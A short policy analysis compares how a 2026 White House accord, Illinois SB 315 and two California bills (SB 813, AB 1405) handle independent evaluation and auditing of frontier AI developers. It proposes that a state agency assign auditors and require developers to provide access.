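The White House accord of September 2026 made independent evaluation one of its four safety measures. Reuters notes that the accord is one page long and doesn't specify how the reviews should work. President Trump has called it "morally binding", but a developer could hire a friendly evaluator, publish nothing and still claim to have complied.

Illinois's SB 315 goes further. According to Charnock and colleagues, it requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. Developers must also retain a third party every year to audit their compliance with these requirements. The word "retain" leaves the choice of auditor to the developer. Because the audit checks compliance, a developer that promised little in its framework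 could pass without anyone attacking its models.

California's legislature has considered two other approaches. The table describes both bills as drafted in 2025.

| Measure | What it requires | What it leaves to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Independent evaluation, as a voluntary commitment | The evaluator, the access, the method and what to publish |
| Illinois SB 315 | A published framework and a yearly independent audit of compliance | The auditor, and much of what the framework promises |
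| California SB 813 | Nothing compulsory; private bodies approved by the state could certify AI models, and certified developers would gain some protection in lawsuits | Whether to seek certification, and from which body |
| California AB 1405 | AI auditors would enrol with a state agency, and people could report an auditor's misconduct | Whether to have an audit at all, unless another law demands one |

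SB 813 would give developers a strong reason to seek outside scrutiny, since protection in lawsuits could be worth a great deal of money. But if several approved bodies competed for the same few customers, the one with the easiest test would have an advantage, and the state would have to withdraw approval from bodies that certified too easily.

AB 1405 focuses on auditors. Its public register would make it harder for an auditor with a record of misconduct to find new clients, but it would not create demand for audits. Illinois has created that demand but has no such register, so each state could borrow from the other.

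All four measures leave the choice of evaluator to the developer. Illinois could change this with a fairly small amendment to its law that has a state agency assign each developer an auditor from an approved list and collect the fee. Because the developer would still control the building and the computers, the law would also have to require it to provide access, and let it withhold findings from publication only where they would reveal a genuine secret.
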